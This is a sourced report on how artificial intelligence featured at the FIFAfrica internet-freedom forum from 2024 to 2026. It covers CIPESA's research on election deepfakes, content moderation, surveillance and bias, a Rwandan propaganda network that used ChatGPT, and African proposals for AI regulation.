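# Artificial intelligence at the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa (FIFAfrica), 2024 to 2026

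## What is FIFAfrica, and how did AI become one of its main subjects?

The Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa (FIFAfrica) is a yearly conference on digital rights, such as free expression, privacy and access to information online. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a policy organisation in Kampala, Uganda, has run it since 2014. (ICT stands for information and communication technology.) In the first years, participants mainly discussed who had internet access and how to get information. By 2024, when the forum met in Dakar, Senegal, artificial intelligence (AI) had its own track. AI was the subject of the forum's research report in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2025, and one of eight themes in Mauritius in 2026.

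### The organiser and the meeting

CIPESA is ten years older than its forum. It traces its origin to 2004 and to a programme of the British government's Department for International Development, which set up CIPESA and one other centre to widen access to information technology in Africa. *Louder Voices*, a study written for the department, had found that people in Africa could not easily or cheaply get timely information about technology policy, and that this kept the policy from being effective or inclusive. CIPESA's name refers only to East and Southern Africa, but it now works across the continent. The Mott Foundation's grant page *General Purposes* lists staff in Uganda, Kenya and Cameroon, and a $200,000 grant from the foundation for 2026 and 2027.

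The forum moves between countries. Earlier editions were held in Uganda, South Africa, Ghana, Ethiopia, Zambia and Tanzania, and the Dakar edition was the first in a French-speaking country. CIPESA works with local partners on each edition. In Senegal the partner was AfricTivistes, a pan-African league of bloggers and online activists, and in Mauritius it was the Halley Movement Coalition. In Namibia one partner was the country's ICT ministry, so a government co-hosted a conference where activists criticise governments. The other was the Namibia Internet Governance Forum, a body for public discussion of internet policy that the cabinet established in 2017.

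CIPESA's lists of expected guests include human rights defenders, journalists and academics, as well as the regulators, telecommunications companies, big online platforms and law enforcement agencies they criticise. According to CIPESA's *Delegates Gather in Dakar for FIFAfrica24* (2024), the keynote panel in Dakar included a content policy manager from Meta, a UNESCO adviser, a member of the Ghana Blind Union and an activist from the domestic workers' movement.

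Most of the programme comes from a public call. Anyone from a ministry to a blogger can propose a panel, a lightning talk (a very short presentation), a skills workshop or an exhibition, and can ask for help with travel costs. Travel funding is limited, and in the call for Dakar, CIPESA (2024) gave preference to session organisers and people who could pay part of their own travel costs. As a result, the programme probably includes more groups that already have a project and some budget.

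The call is open, but CIPESA chooses its themes. In *The FIFAfrica25 Agenda and Speaker Lineup Is Live!* (2025), CIPESA said the themes of the Windhoek programme had emerged from the public call. But the seven themes it listed, including "the implications of AI", were the same seven tracks that the call had asked applicants to fit. AI's place on the list is therefore good evidence of what CIPESA wanted to discuss, but only indirect evidence of what African organisations were working on.

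Each forum begins with two or three days of pre-events, which are trainings, closed strategy meetings and gatherings of existing networks. Many are by invitation, but outsiders can sign up for some. Two main days of plenaries and parallel sessions follow. At the closing ceremony, CIPESA launches its *State of Internet Freedom in Africa* report, a research study on a new subject each year.

The record of these meetings consists of CIPESA's agendas, announcements and research reports, blog posts by participating organisations, and a few press articles. Many of the participants who wrote about the forum have ties to CIPESA, which organises it. CIPESA is a member of both the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on internet access and rights, and the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society together on free expression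 and privacy. Texts published by other organisations can also be CIPESA's own work. *Digital authoritarianism a growing concern* (2024), published by the Press Council of South Africa, repeats CIPESA's summary of its own 2024 report almost word for word.

### Dakar, 2024: AI and elections

"Implications of AI" was one of seven tracks in Dakar, alongside older subjects such as digital inclusion, freedom of expression and disinformation. CIPESA's *Shaping the Future of Digital Democracy in Africa as FIFAfrica24 Kicks Off* (2024) lists the track but none of its sessions. In *FIFAfrica24* (2024), the co-host AfricTivistes recalled discussions of digital sovereignty, free expression, inclusion and disinformation. The broadcaster Africanews later covered the cost of internet access, censorship and the needs of people with disabilities, and did not mention AI. The track presumably had sessions,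 but none of these accounts gives their titles or speakers.

At the opening, Wairagala Wakabi, CIPESA's executive director, named Senegal's "commitment to artificial intelligence" and its approach to data governance among the reasons the country suited the forum. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and profit from data. It matters for AI because developers build AI systems from data, much of it about people who had no say in how it was used.

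CIPESA announced 55 sessions and more than 150 speakers for the Dakar meeting. Afterwards, AfricTivistes reported 39 sessions, 117 speakers and 450 participants from 40 countries. That attendance figure is close to CIPESA's count of over 420 delegates on the opening day. The session counts may differ because AfricTivistes described a three-day event, while CIPESA had announced four days.

AI is easier to find in the report on technology and elections that CIPESA launched at the end of the Forum. At least 20 African countries had a vote scheduled that year. The researchers interviewed specialists in digital rights, elections and technology, and reviewed laws, policies and earlier studies. Their main conclusion was that most authoritarian governments had used technology selectively to entrench themselves, by shutting down the internet, censoring news outlets, monitoring particular people and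 passing restrictive laws. Biometric registration, which identifies voters by fingerprints or other bodily features, had raised hopes of cleaner elections, but many countries had not seen the full benefit. Expensive data and devices also kept rural and marginalised people from taking part in political debate and getting basic information about voting. The researchers saw more progress in Ghana, Namibia and South Africa, where officials used technology to register voters, count and transmit results, and inform the public.

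The researchers described AI-made disinformation as a growing threat and said people had used AI tools in Rwanda and South Africa to make deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. Platforms had responded slowly, and differently from one country to the next. But the researchers also found that parties, candidates, observers and election authorities had adopted AI for elections in few African countries. Where they had, they used it on a small scale, with some good results. Interviews and document reviews can establish that deepfakes circulated, but not how many voters saw them or changed their minds because of them. The description of a growing threat therefore rests on the reasonable judgement of informed people.

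In its recommendations, CIPESA treated AI as one technology among several. It wanted laws to govern the use of technology, including AI, in elections. It wanted civil society groups, academics and the media to teach the public about AI governance so that people could hold platforms and governments to account. It also wanted election authorities to publish independent audits and impact assessments of the systems they buy.

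### Windhoek, 2025: AI as the subject of the report

CIPESA kept the AI track for the 2025 edition, which ran from 22 to 26 September. It suggested that applicants cover gaps in regulation, policy readiness, how people use AI, localisation (fitting technology to local languages and conditions) and content regulation. When it announced the Namibian partners, CIPESA also connected AI governance to local history. It presented AI and information integrity (the accuracy and reliability of the information people depend on, especially around elections) as a new test of the commitment made in the 1991 Windhoek Declaration on a free and pluralistic press.

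The Danish Institute for Human Rights and CIPESA scheduled a full day of AI training for 23 September for national human rights institutions (NHRIs), which monitor human rights in their countries and are funded but not directed by the state. CIPESA described the training as preparation for a regional consultation the next day. The same two hosts and the International Commission of Jurists were to hold that consultation on what states and companies owe people when digital technology harms their rights. Then, on the first main day, CIPESA and Pollicy, a Ugandan organisation working on data and gender, hosted a 90-minute session called "Towards Effective Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa".

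That is not much AI for a five-day meeting. Before the forum, APC (2025) published a schedule of the events its members and partners were taking part in. Of its two dozen entries, only the training and the panel have AI in their titles. The schedule leaves out events that other groups organised, and sessions on disinformation or children's rights could also have covered AI, so two is the minimum number of events that dealt with it.

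The closing ceremony made Windhoek the AI edition, because CIPESA used it to launch *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Africa*, a study of 14 countries. In *Reflections on Internet Governance, Platform Accountability, and AI at FIFAfrica 2025*, Elonnai Hickok (2025), managing director of the Global Network Initiative, wrote of AI discussions "throughout the week", which suggests that the subject had spread beyond its own track by then. She picked AI as one of three themes that mattered most to her organisation's work, but she was not ranking the whole programme.

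### Mauritius, 2026: AI among eight themes

CIPESA again mentioned AI when it explained why it chose Mauritius as host. *The Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 (FIFAfrica26) Heads to Mauritius!* cites the country's high ranking in an index of how ready governments are to use AI, and its National AI Unit. The announcement also praises Mauritius for protecting free expression online. However, in *Mauritius shows the digital way, but will Africa listen?*, Frank Kisakye (2026), a journalist at the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, reports that the country's ICT minister, Avinash Ramtohul, admitted at the closing ceremony that the government had slowed the internet and blocked social media on 1 November 2024, and promised that it would not happen again.

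The forum ran from 28 September to 1 October, with 18 pre-events and 41 sessions in the main programme. CIPESA's *FIFAfrica26 Agenda Reveals Africa's Tech Ecosystem is Keeping in Tandem* (2026) lists eight themes, one of which covered AI and other emerging technologies. The others were control over data (including national sovereignty over it), the accountability of online platforms, online safety and security, trade and the digital economy, inclusion, movement building, and democracy and public participation.

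CIPESA drew the programme from more than 450 submissions. That figure includes both session proposals and applications for travel support, so it can't be compared with the 41 sessions to work out an acceptance rate. The organisers thanked people who had sent in either kind in an earlier notice, collected in CIPESA's *It's Almost Time For FIFAfrica26! Discover the Agenda. Meet the Speakers* (2026).

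Attendance is uncertain too. Le Mauricien's *FIFAFRICA26* (2026), a local newspaper report, gives more than 300 delegates from 60 countries. APC's *FIFAfrica26* (2026) gives around 500 participants, close to the "over 500" that CIPESA and APC had both forecast. People could also follow the forum online, which might explain the difference, but neither account explains how attendance was counted.

CIPESA named twelve organisations for the AI discussions. Several work on rights or AI policy: Digital Action, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the free-expression group Article 19, and two coalitions, the African Internet Rights Alliance and the Digital Rights Alliance of Africa. BBC Media Action and the investigative newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored come from the media. The others are UNESCO, the UN refugee agency, and the Oversight Board,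 which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post.

The presence of a refugee agency makes sense because migration was one of the angles CIPESA announced, along with child online safety, media regulation, digital markets and digital democracy. CIPESA said it kept AI on the programme because the subject overlaps with data protection, worker rights, access to information, information integrity and democracy.

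All of this comes from the agenda CIPESA published on 27 September, the day before the forum opened. It lists the planned speakers and topics, but doesn't record what anyone said. Some plans may also have changed. CIPESA had announced the ICT minister as keynote speaker, but Le Mauricien quotes the minister for the civil service at the opening and mentions the ICT minister only at the close.

The longest AI events with known times were again pre-events. The APC (2026) schedule lists a half-day workshop on 28 September about the legal risks that African AI rules may pose to civil society organisations, and a full-day event on 29 September about building AI governance frameworks "that Serve Local Realities". CIPESA co-hosted both.

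AI was one of seven themes in 2024 and 2025 and one of eight in 2026, so its share of the themes did not grow. The amount of identifiable work on AI did grow, from a track with no named sessions in Dakar to two workshops and a dozen listed organisations in Mauritius. Better documentation may explain part of that growth, but it is less likely to explain the 2025 report, because a study of 14 countries takes a good deal of money and staff time.

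The forum also still covered its older subjects, such as internet shutdowns. Maria Xynou works for the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which measures internet censorship. Her *OONI at FIFAfrica 2026* (Xynou, 2026) lists a legal workshop and a panel on internet shutdowns as highlights, and mentions AI governance only in a list of topics on the agenda. Her team had helped to build a network at the venue that deliberately blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms so that participants could practise detecting a block.

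The yearly report also moved on to digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared, state-backed systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange between institutions, such as a national digital ID that people need to open a bank account or collect a benefit. In CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26* (2026), the organisers said they chose the topic because existing work had dealt mostly with technical design, economic efficiency and service delivery, and much less with human rights. They wanted to publish evidence from 11 countries before such systems became any harder to change.

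## What harms from AI did the forum's research and speakers describe?

The forum's fullest account of AI harms is *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, a study of 14 countries that CIPESA launched in Windhoek. It describes four main risks: election disinformation, poor content moderation, surveillance, and bias against people who are missing from the data. Speakers raised similar harms and gave more attention to women in politics and to indigenous cultures. There is good evidence that many of the incidents happened, but much less evidence of how common they were or how much damage they did.

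### How CIPESA did the research

CIPESA worked with local researchers in Egypt, Tunisia, Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Cameroon, Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia, South Africa, Namibia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique. They reviewed studies, policies and press reports, compared national laws, and interviewed officials, academics, journalists, activists, company staff, technologists and social media users. They picked interviewees for what they were likely to know instead of drawing a random sample. The methodology chapter does not give the number of interviews.

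This method is a sensible way to map a new subject. Local researchers can find cases that an outsider would miss, and interviews can show how a ministry or newsroom uses a tool. But the researchers could mostly collect only cases that somebody had already noticed. They would find more deepfakes in a country with busy fact-checkers than in a country with none, even if the same number circulated in both. As with CIPESA's 2024 report on elections, the method could not show how many people a harm had reached.

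### What AI was useful for

CIPESA's chapter on the benefits of AI is about twice as long as its chapter on the risks. Several of the examples of benefits come from tax offices. Tunisia's finance ministry detects tax fraud with a tool developed with a university in Tunis, and Uganda's revenue authority uses machine learning to look for evasion. The South African Revenue Service reportedly makes 75% of its tax assessments with AI products, though CIPESA took that figure from a Microsoft blog.

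Other tools help people track government spending. In Nigeria, the civic group BudgIT built Bimi, a chatbot that answers questions about government data. CIPESA describes Sauti ya Bajeti ("voice of the budget"), a platform on which residents of Machakos County, Kenya, can query and track public spending. CIPESA's source is a page from the Open Gov Challenge, in which governments pledge reforms, so it is better evidence that the platform was planned than that residents use it.

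The language tools may matter most to people technology companies have neglected. Khaya translates Twi, Dagbani, Ga and Fante, all spoken in Ghana, and another Ghanaian app, DeafCanTalk, translates between speech and sign language. Fact-checkers also used AI to fight election disinformation, some of which AI had helped to produce. During Ghana's 2024 elections, a coalition of fact-checkers monitored social media with AI tools and ran WhatsApp chatbots and bulk text alerts in 45 local languages.

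Much of this evidence shows that a tool exists, but less of it shows how well the tool works. In Cameroon, for example, agricultural advisers reported that pest identification apps had cut crop losses by up to 25% in pilot areas. That is the best result from those areas, and farmers elsewhere may do worse. CIPESA also found that AI use was uneven, and often concentrated in capital cities and among organisations with more money.

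### The four risks

CIPESA gave election disinformation the most space. In November 2024, during Namibia's election period, an AI-generated video circulated in which Joe Biden, then the US president, appeared to support the ruling Swapo party and its candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, who went on to win. Another fake video showed her collapsing, which reinforced claims that she was old and unwell. CIPESA gives no evidence that the videos changed how people voted.

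Some of the cases on CIPESA's list do not clearly involve AI. It includes a video about Bill Gates launching "maggot milk" in South Africa, but the fact-check it cites traces the claim to an old video of a discontinued dairy alternative. It also includes a clip of Senegal's president telling France to leave the country alone, which fact-checkers identified as an old, altered video of a different politician. For Cameroon, CIPESA reports more than 50 instances of disinformation with AI-made images and deepfakes during municipal elections in 2024, but its footnote leads to a declaration from June 2023, which cannot be evidence about 2024. Enough of the cases are solid to show that the problem is real, but the list is weaker evidence of its scale than its length suggests.

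It also matters who pays attention, as Kenya's 2024 protests against a finance bill show. Accounts on the government's side promoted hashtags against the protesters. In *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024), DFRLab, a disinformation research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compared the two sides' hashtags and found that the anti-government ones received far more engagement.

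Content moderation can fail by leaving up dangerous posts or by taking down legitimate ones. CIPESA's gravest example is the 2020 to 2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, when platforms failed to detect genocidal content in local languages and amplified it. Part of the cause was how Facebook staffed its Nairobi hub, which had too few moderators who could read Tigrinya and Amharic, so better software alone might not have prevented the failure. CIPESA also reports that automated systems in Kenya took down legitimate political posts, satire and activism.

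On surveillance, CIPESA says Zimbabwe's government signed a deal in 2021 with two Chinese companies, CloudWalk and Hikvision, to hand over biometric data for training facial recognition systems. CIPESA connects the deal to a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves because they fear being watched. It also cites a 2023 interview study from the Journal of Human Rights Practice, in which people in Uganda and Zimbabwe said they held back their opinions, avoided anyone they thought the state was watching, and found it harder to trust others and organise politically.

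Those interviews are good evidence about state surveillance, but they do not separate the effect of facial recognition from that of older methods. CIPESA's other examples also leave the role of AI unclear. For instance, it lists the use of Pegasus against Rwandan journalists and dissidents under AI-powered surveillance, but Pegasus is spyware that breaks into phones, and CIPESA does not explain what AI adds to it. Still, facial recognition doesn't have to work well to have a chilling effect, because people may stay away from a protest if they believe a camera can recognise them.

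The evidence is weakest for bias. CIPESA warns that systems built on foreign data may produce unfair decisions about credit, healthcare and social protection, especially for women, rural people and minorities. But its section on bias does not name an African system in which someone measured such decisions. The most concrete finding, cited elsewhere in the study, is about what chatbots write rather than decisions about people. Researchers at the United Nations Development Programme found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot reflected the cultures of very highly developed countries more strongly than those of less developed ones.

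Lending would be a good place to look for the more serious harm. The telecoms company MTN and the credit bureau TransUnion use phone call records to score South Africans with little or no credit history. CIPESA counts this as a benefit because it can open up credit to people lenders would otherwise reject. The system could also give low scores to people who share a phone or make few calls, but checking this would require comparing its decisions across groups.

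### The AI-written posts from Rwanda

CIPESA reports that researchers found at least 464 accounts supporting Rwanda's government in June 2024 that were using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce 650,000 messages on X. The messages imitated authentic support and crowded out critics. *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications* (Nanfuka, 2025), CIPESA's summary of the study, gives the case as an example of surveillance. The full study classifies it as disinformation, which fits better because the accounts were spreading propaganda rather than monitoring people.

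CIPESA's footnote cites an Africa Confidential news article, *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024). The underlying research is *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a study from the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina, which looks for coordinated influence campaigns online.

At the end of May 2024, a network of journalists published Forbidden Stories' investigation *Rwanda Classified*. It included evidence about the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan journalist who had criticised the government. The Clemson researchers then saw a group of accounts flood the discussion with posts supporting President Paul Kagame. In an article for The Conversation, *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), the study's lead author, Morgan Wack, described how the researchers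 identified these accounts.

Some of the operators carelessly posted the instructions they had given to ChatGPT along with its answer. Africa Confidential quotes one answer that began "Sure, here are 50 content ideas" and then offered posts thanking the ruling party. The researchers could trace related accounts through such mistakes, shared hashtags and regular posting patterns. Most of the messages went out during working hours, with fewer on weekends, which suggests that people were posting them as part of a day job.

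Earlier propaganda networks often copied the same text across many accounts, and platforms can detect identical posts fairly easily. With ChatGPT, the operators could word the same point in many different ways, much faster than by hand.

The network had posted more than 650,000 messages since January 2024. According to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), 52% of the content was about the conflict in eastern Congo, where UN experts say Rwandan troops have fought alongside the M23 rebel group. Another 16% targeted Kagame's critics, and the rest praised his achievements. One hashtag calling for the disarmament of a mainly Hutu militia in Congo appeared in over 145,000 posts. CIPESA discusses the case as election manipulation, and some accounts did campaign for Kagame before the July 2024 vote, but most of the content was about the Congo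 conflict.

It is also unclear how many of the 650,000 messages a language model wrote. Wack's article gives that number as the network's total output and says separately that the network used AI tools, but VOA and CIPESA describe all 650,000 as posts made with AI. The safer reading is that the network used ChatGPT for an unknown share of its posts.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, investigated after the Clemson researchers published their findings. In *Rwandan election content* (2024), it said it had banned a set of accounts that originated in Rwanda, and then banned new ones that were producing similar posts. It found at least thousands of posts from the operation on X. None of the posts it identified had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and many had none. Hashtags the network promoted sometimes reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, but other people were using them too.

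OpenAI's engagement figures suggest that the posts had a small audience. These figures are the best evidence here, although OpenAI has an interest in showing that misuse of its product had little effect, and it could only check the posts it found. Flooding a hashtag can still bury other people's posts, even if the flooding posts get no likes. CIPESA says the messages crowded out critics, but that describes what the operators were trying to do, and neither OpenAI nor Wack measured whether critics lost readers.

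The sources also disagree on who ran the campaign. VOA attributes it to Kagame's government. OpenAI linked it to individuals in Rwanda, and Africa Confidential describes the apparent coordinators as people aligned with the government. Posting during office hours is consistent with an organised operation, but it doesn't show who employed the people posting.

The bans did not stop everyone involved. Forbidden Stories later found that an account on the Clemson list had posted images made with Grok, the AI built into X. The images showed the presidents of South Africa and Congo above piles of minerals. Other accounts posted one of the images at least five times in four days.

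### Do stronger democracies get better results from AI?

In CIPESA's research, Nanfuka calls the political environment "a crucial determinant of AI's trajectory" and says strong democracies generally get a positive outcome. She names South Africa, Ghana, Namibia and Senegal as the likely leaders, and Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Rwanda as countries that may use AI for repression.

This is plausible because independent courts, journalists and regulators can expose a harmful system and stop it. Kenya's High Court, for example, ruled that the company Worldcoin had illegally collected people's biometric data without obtaining proper consent or assessing the risks. A government that controls its courts and press can avoid that kind of check.

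CIPESA supports the claim with published country scores, which the table below gives for Nanfuka's eight countries. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI, also out of 100. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) rates a country's wider preparedness for AI, including infrastructure, skills and regulation.

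| Country | Freedom (Freedom House) | Government AI readiness (Oxford Insights) | AI preparedness (IMF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 81 | 52.91 | 0.50 |
| Ghana | 80 | 43.30 | 0.43 |
| Namibia | 73 | 33.28 | 0.42 |
| Senegal | 69 | 46.11 | 0.40 |
| Rwanda | 21 | 51.25 | 0.44 |
| Egypt | 18 | 55.63 | 0.39 |
| Ethiopia | 18 | 38.34 | 0.25 |
| Cameroon | 15 | 33.46 | 0.34 |

Egypt has the highest government readiness score of all 14 countries, and Namibia has the third lowest. Across all 14, the correlation between freedom and government readiness is only about 0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With the IMF's index, the correlation rises to about 0.56, so whether democracy seems to matter depends largely on which index is used. The higher correlation might also reflect income rather than freedom, since South Africa and Namibia also have the highest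 incomes per person in the study. Fourteen countries are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

Neither index measures whether AI has made people's lives better or worse. A government can be well prepared to use AI and then use it to watch its opponents. CIPESA also documented harms in democracies. South Africa and Namibia both had election deepfakes, and Ghana and South Africa are among the countries with "smart city" surveillance systems. Free countries may look worse than they are because their journalists and fact-checkers can document more of the harm. CIPESA has a reasonable case that democracies are better at exposing and correcting the misuse of AI, but its comparison doesn't show that they suffer less of it.

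### What speakers described

In Windhoek, Zara Schroeder of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, spoke about elections and AI in West Africa. According to Research ICT Africa's *Shaping Internet Freedom in Africa*, she described disinformation, deepfakes and coordinated online attacks as growing threats. She said that women are disproportionately the targets, and that attackers use AI-generated disinformation about them to facilitate gender-based violence and drive them out of civic life.

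Schroeder drew on a UNESCO-funded research project, but the organisation's account of her talk includes neither the number of attacks nor any named case. CIPESA's study includes a related example from Kenya's 2022 elections, when female candidates faced targeted attacks online. This kind of harm is easy to miss in research on whether deepfakes change votes. A fake can hurt a candidate even if nobody believes it, because she may stop campaigning or decide never to run as a result of the abuse.

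Participants in Windhoek also discussed Meta's removal of content related to Namibia's Himba community, which the Oversight Board overturned in June 2025. Hickok wrote that the case showed that automated moderation can overlook indigenous identities and practices. Participants asked whether global platforms can accommodate different cultures and still keep people safe, and speakers called for moderation that accounts for context, intent and culture.

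One overturned removal can't show how often Meta makes this mistake. But together with the Tigray example, it shows why platforms can't fix moderation in Africa just by making their systems stricter or more lenient. Stricter systems might catch more incitement but also remove more legitimate cultural content. To do better on both, moderators and their software need to understand the content they review. Hickok also reported concern about the lack of language models in indigenous African languages, which participants saw as a symptom of exclusion as well as a technical gap.

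The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which co-sponsored the forum for the first time that year, held a panel on digital dissent in the AI era. HRF (2025) named the speakers as Farida Nabourema, a Togolese democracy activist, Agather Atuhaire, a Ugandan activist, and Kelvin Ndemo, a Kenyan civic technologist. Its notice doesn't describe their arguments. AI can also support dissent, at least in Kenya, where CIPESA found that people used AI tools for online campaigns during the finance bill protests.

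In Mauritius a year later, concern about surveillance extended to ordinary government services. Esther Nyapendi, of the Women of Uganda Network, told APC that Uganda's government platforms raised considerable concern about privacy, especially for women and girls. She expressed interest in auditing the systems to learn how they work and what data they collect from different groups, particularly minorities. She did not report a specific misuse of data.

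Less is on record about what speakers in Mauritius said on data workers, migration or automated decisions. CIPESA's 2025 study is still the more specific source on data workers. It reports that content moderators and people who prepare training data in Nairobi, Accra and Gulu in northern Uganda earned less than $1.50 an hour and had to look at traumatic material. In Kenya, some of these workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for fair pay and mental health protections.

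## What rules for AI and data did participants ask for?

The participants whose views on regulation are on record mostly wanted governments to pass AI rules that protect human rights. They agreed less on how much to borrow from Europe, and few of them explained who would enforce new laws in countries where regulators already lack staff and money. CIPESA made the most detailed demands, first in its 2025 study and then, more specifically, in 2026 comments to Kenya's data protection regulator. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is the closest thing to a shared plan, but governments don't have to follow it.

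### The Continental AI Strategy

Ministers from member states adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra, Ghana. The strategy calls on governments to write national AI strategies, train and keep specialists, raise domestic funding for AI, support start-ups and develop flexible rules for the risks of advanced systems.

The African Union (AU) wants governments to start by applying the laws they already have, such as those on data protection, consumer rights, competition and access to information. They should then look for gaps, for example in protections for gig workers, standards for public agencies that buy AI systems, and approval rules for AI in medical devices. The AU also recommends impact assessments and independent bodies that can enforce standards and give people redress. Public registers would list the AI systems in use in each country,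 the people they may affect and how to complain. A continental ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems that could significantly affect African societies.

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, through 2026, the AU and its members were to create governance frameworks, write national strategies and start raising money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028.

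None of this binds governments, because the document is a policy strategy, not a treaty. It gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy. The section on raising money gives no amounts. Elsewhere the AU proposes a financing strategy, a regional fund and two forums on financing, which are steps towards finding money rather than a budget.

Participants in the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), a separate training programme, examined these weaknesses in late October 2026. Over five days, they took assigned roles, such as regulator or company representative, and negotiated a joint assessment of the strategy. Yao Amevi Sossou, founder of a youth internet governance forum in Benin, played a campaigner for children and people with disabilities. He writes in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* that the strategy makes strong commitments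 to rights and inclusion but has few mechanisms to make them binding, funded or enforceable. The group's assessment called for measures including human rights impact assessments, fair procurement and sustainable financing. The AU Commission was a partner of the school, and the assessment was meant to inform the union's policy review.

The strategy already recommends some of what Sossou wants, including registers and redress, but it has no rule about who must provide them, by when and with whose money. He also acknowledges that it is hard to test a non-binding strategy as if it were a law.

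Keeping the strategy flexible is defensible because AU members differ widely in electricity supply, broadband, skills and data laws. The union plans to adapt its support to each country and wants to draft model laws that governments can change to suit their needs. The least prepared governments might accept a single binding text only if it were very weak, or they might sign it and then ignore it. The drawback of flexibility is that a government can praise the strategy without carrying out any of it.

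The recorded references to the strategy at FIFAfrica are short and favourable. In a keynote that Frans Nghitila delivered on her behalf, Namibia's ICT minister, Emma Theofelus, named it among the frameworks that give Africa "a roadmap" towards an inclusive future that respects rights (*Namibia champions digital freedom and inclusion at FIFAfrica 2025*, 2025). The preamble of *The African Declaration on Digital Freedom and Democracy* (CIPESA, 2025), which participants adopted in Windhoek, also cites the strategy. In its 2025 study, CIPESA recommends that national AI laws align with it. The published accounts of the Windhoek and Mauritius meetings describe no debate about whether governments are carrying out the strategy.

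### What the law covered in 2025

When CIPESA published its study in September 2025, none of the 14 countries had a comprehensive AI law. Over the previous two years, nine of them had launched national AI strategies or worked on basic policy frameworks: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Tunisia. Professional bodies had also written guidelines for their members, including lawyers in Nigeria and journalists in Kenya and South Africa.

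Most of the government documents were not binding and had no clear deadlines or dedicated means of enforcement. They increasingly mentioned human rights, but CIPESA found that civic freedoms often came second to economic growth and innovation. Some plans also stalled. Ghana shelved its strategy for 2023 to 2033 and began a new one, without ever opening the Responsible AI Office proposed in the first. Egypt had not yet set up its planned Responsible AI Centre.

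In the meantime, regulators and courts had to apply older laws on data protection, cybercrime, copyright and consumer rights to AI. This can work well when the harm resembles one those laws already cover, as when Kenya's High Court relied on the Data Protection Act in its ruling against Worldcoin. But CIPESA considers these laws too general for problems such as biased algorithms, AI-generated content and decisions that nobody can explain. A data protection law may give a rejected borrower some rights over her data but no way to find out whether the lender's model treats women unfairly.

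By June 2026, Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled AI bills, and Egypt and Nigeria were considering legislation, according to the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Theofelus had told the forum in 2025 that Namibia's government was also working on a draft AI bill. Yilma and Mutung'u describe a trend and do not cover every country, so they may have left out other bills.

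Kenya's bill, from Senator Karen Nyamu, had its first reading on 2 April 2026. According to the official digest, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill aims to ensure the ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI while fostering innovation and protecting human rights. It would create an AI Commissioner. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on the Kenyan parliament-tracking site Mzalendo, lists it at the second reading stage with no recorded vote.

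### What CIPESA recommended

CIPESA wants each country to pass a comprehensive AI law after open consultation. The law should require transparency about how algorithms work, human oversight of them, clear liability when they cause harm, and a right to redress. CIPESA also wants compulsory human rights impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whose rights a system could harm and how to prevent that harm. Independent bodies with enough money and expertise should be able to audit systems, investigate violations and handle complaints.

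CIPESA asks that governments be required to disclose what AI they buy and explain what it is for. It also asks companies to disclose where their training data comes from, label AI-generated content and submit high-impact systems to independent audits.

These recommendations are fairly general. CIPESA was more specific in 2026, when Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked for comments on two draft guidance notes, one on AI and one on emerging technologies. The drafts are a rare case of an African regulator setting out its own position. CIPESA scheduled a session on the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, for regulators, members of parliament and judges at the forum in Mauritius, but the published accounts do not quote any data protection authority on AI.

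The Kenyan regulator's draft on AI would require organisations to register before they deploy a system that processes personal data. It would also prohibit real-time biometric surveillance without legal authority. CIPESA pointed out that this would leave police or companies free to search stored images of faces and irises, with similar risks to privacy. CIPESA wanted organisations to submit an impact assessment before they process any biometric data.

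CIPESA found other gaps. The regulator's table of high-risk systems left out AI used in politics, although Kenya has a general election in 2027. The draft protected users of AI systems but not the Kenyans who label data and moderate content to train them. CIPESA also wanted the rules to cover social media feeds, because these shape what most Kenyans see far more than office chatbots do. And it wanted citizens to be able to challenge decisions that public bodies make with AI, just as they can challenge those of private companies.

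CIPESA called for a complete ban on real-time biometric identification in public spaces, but also for rules that would let law enforcement identify people remotely with a judge's warrant and independent oversight. The two demands are consistent only if the warrants cover searches of recorded images and not live cameras.

### Should African countries copy the EU?

Research ICT Africa concluded from the Windhoek forum that African countries urgently need AI rules, especially to prevent misuse around elections, and that they should fit those rules to African conditions instead of copying them from the Global North. In her talk there, Zara Schroeder also asked for governance that takes account of gender.

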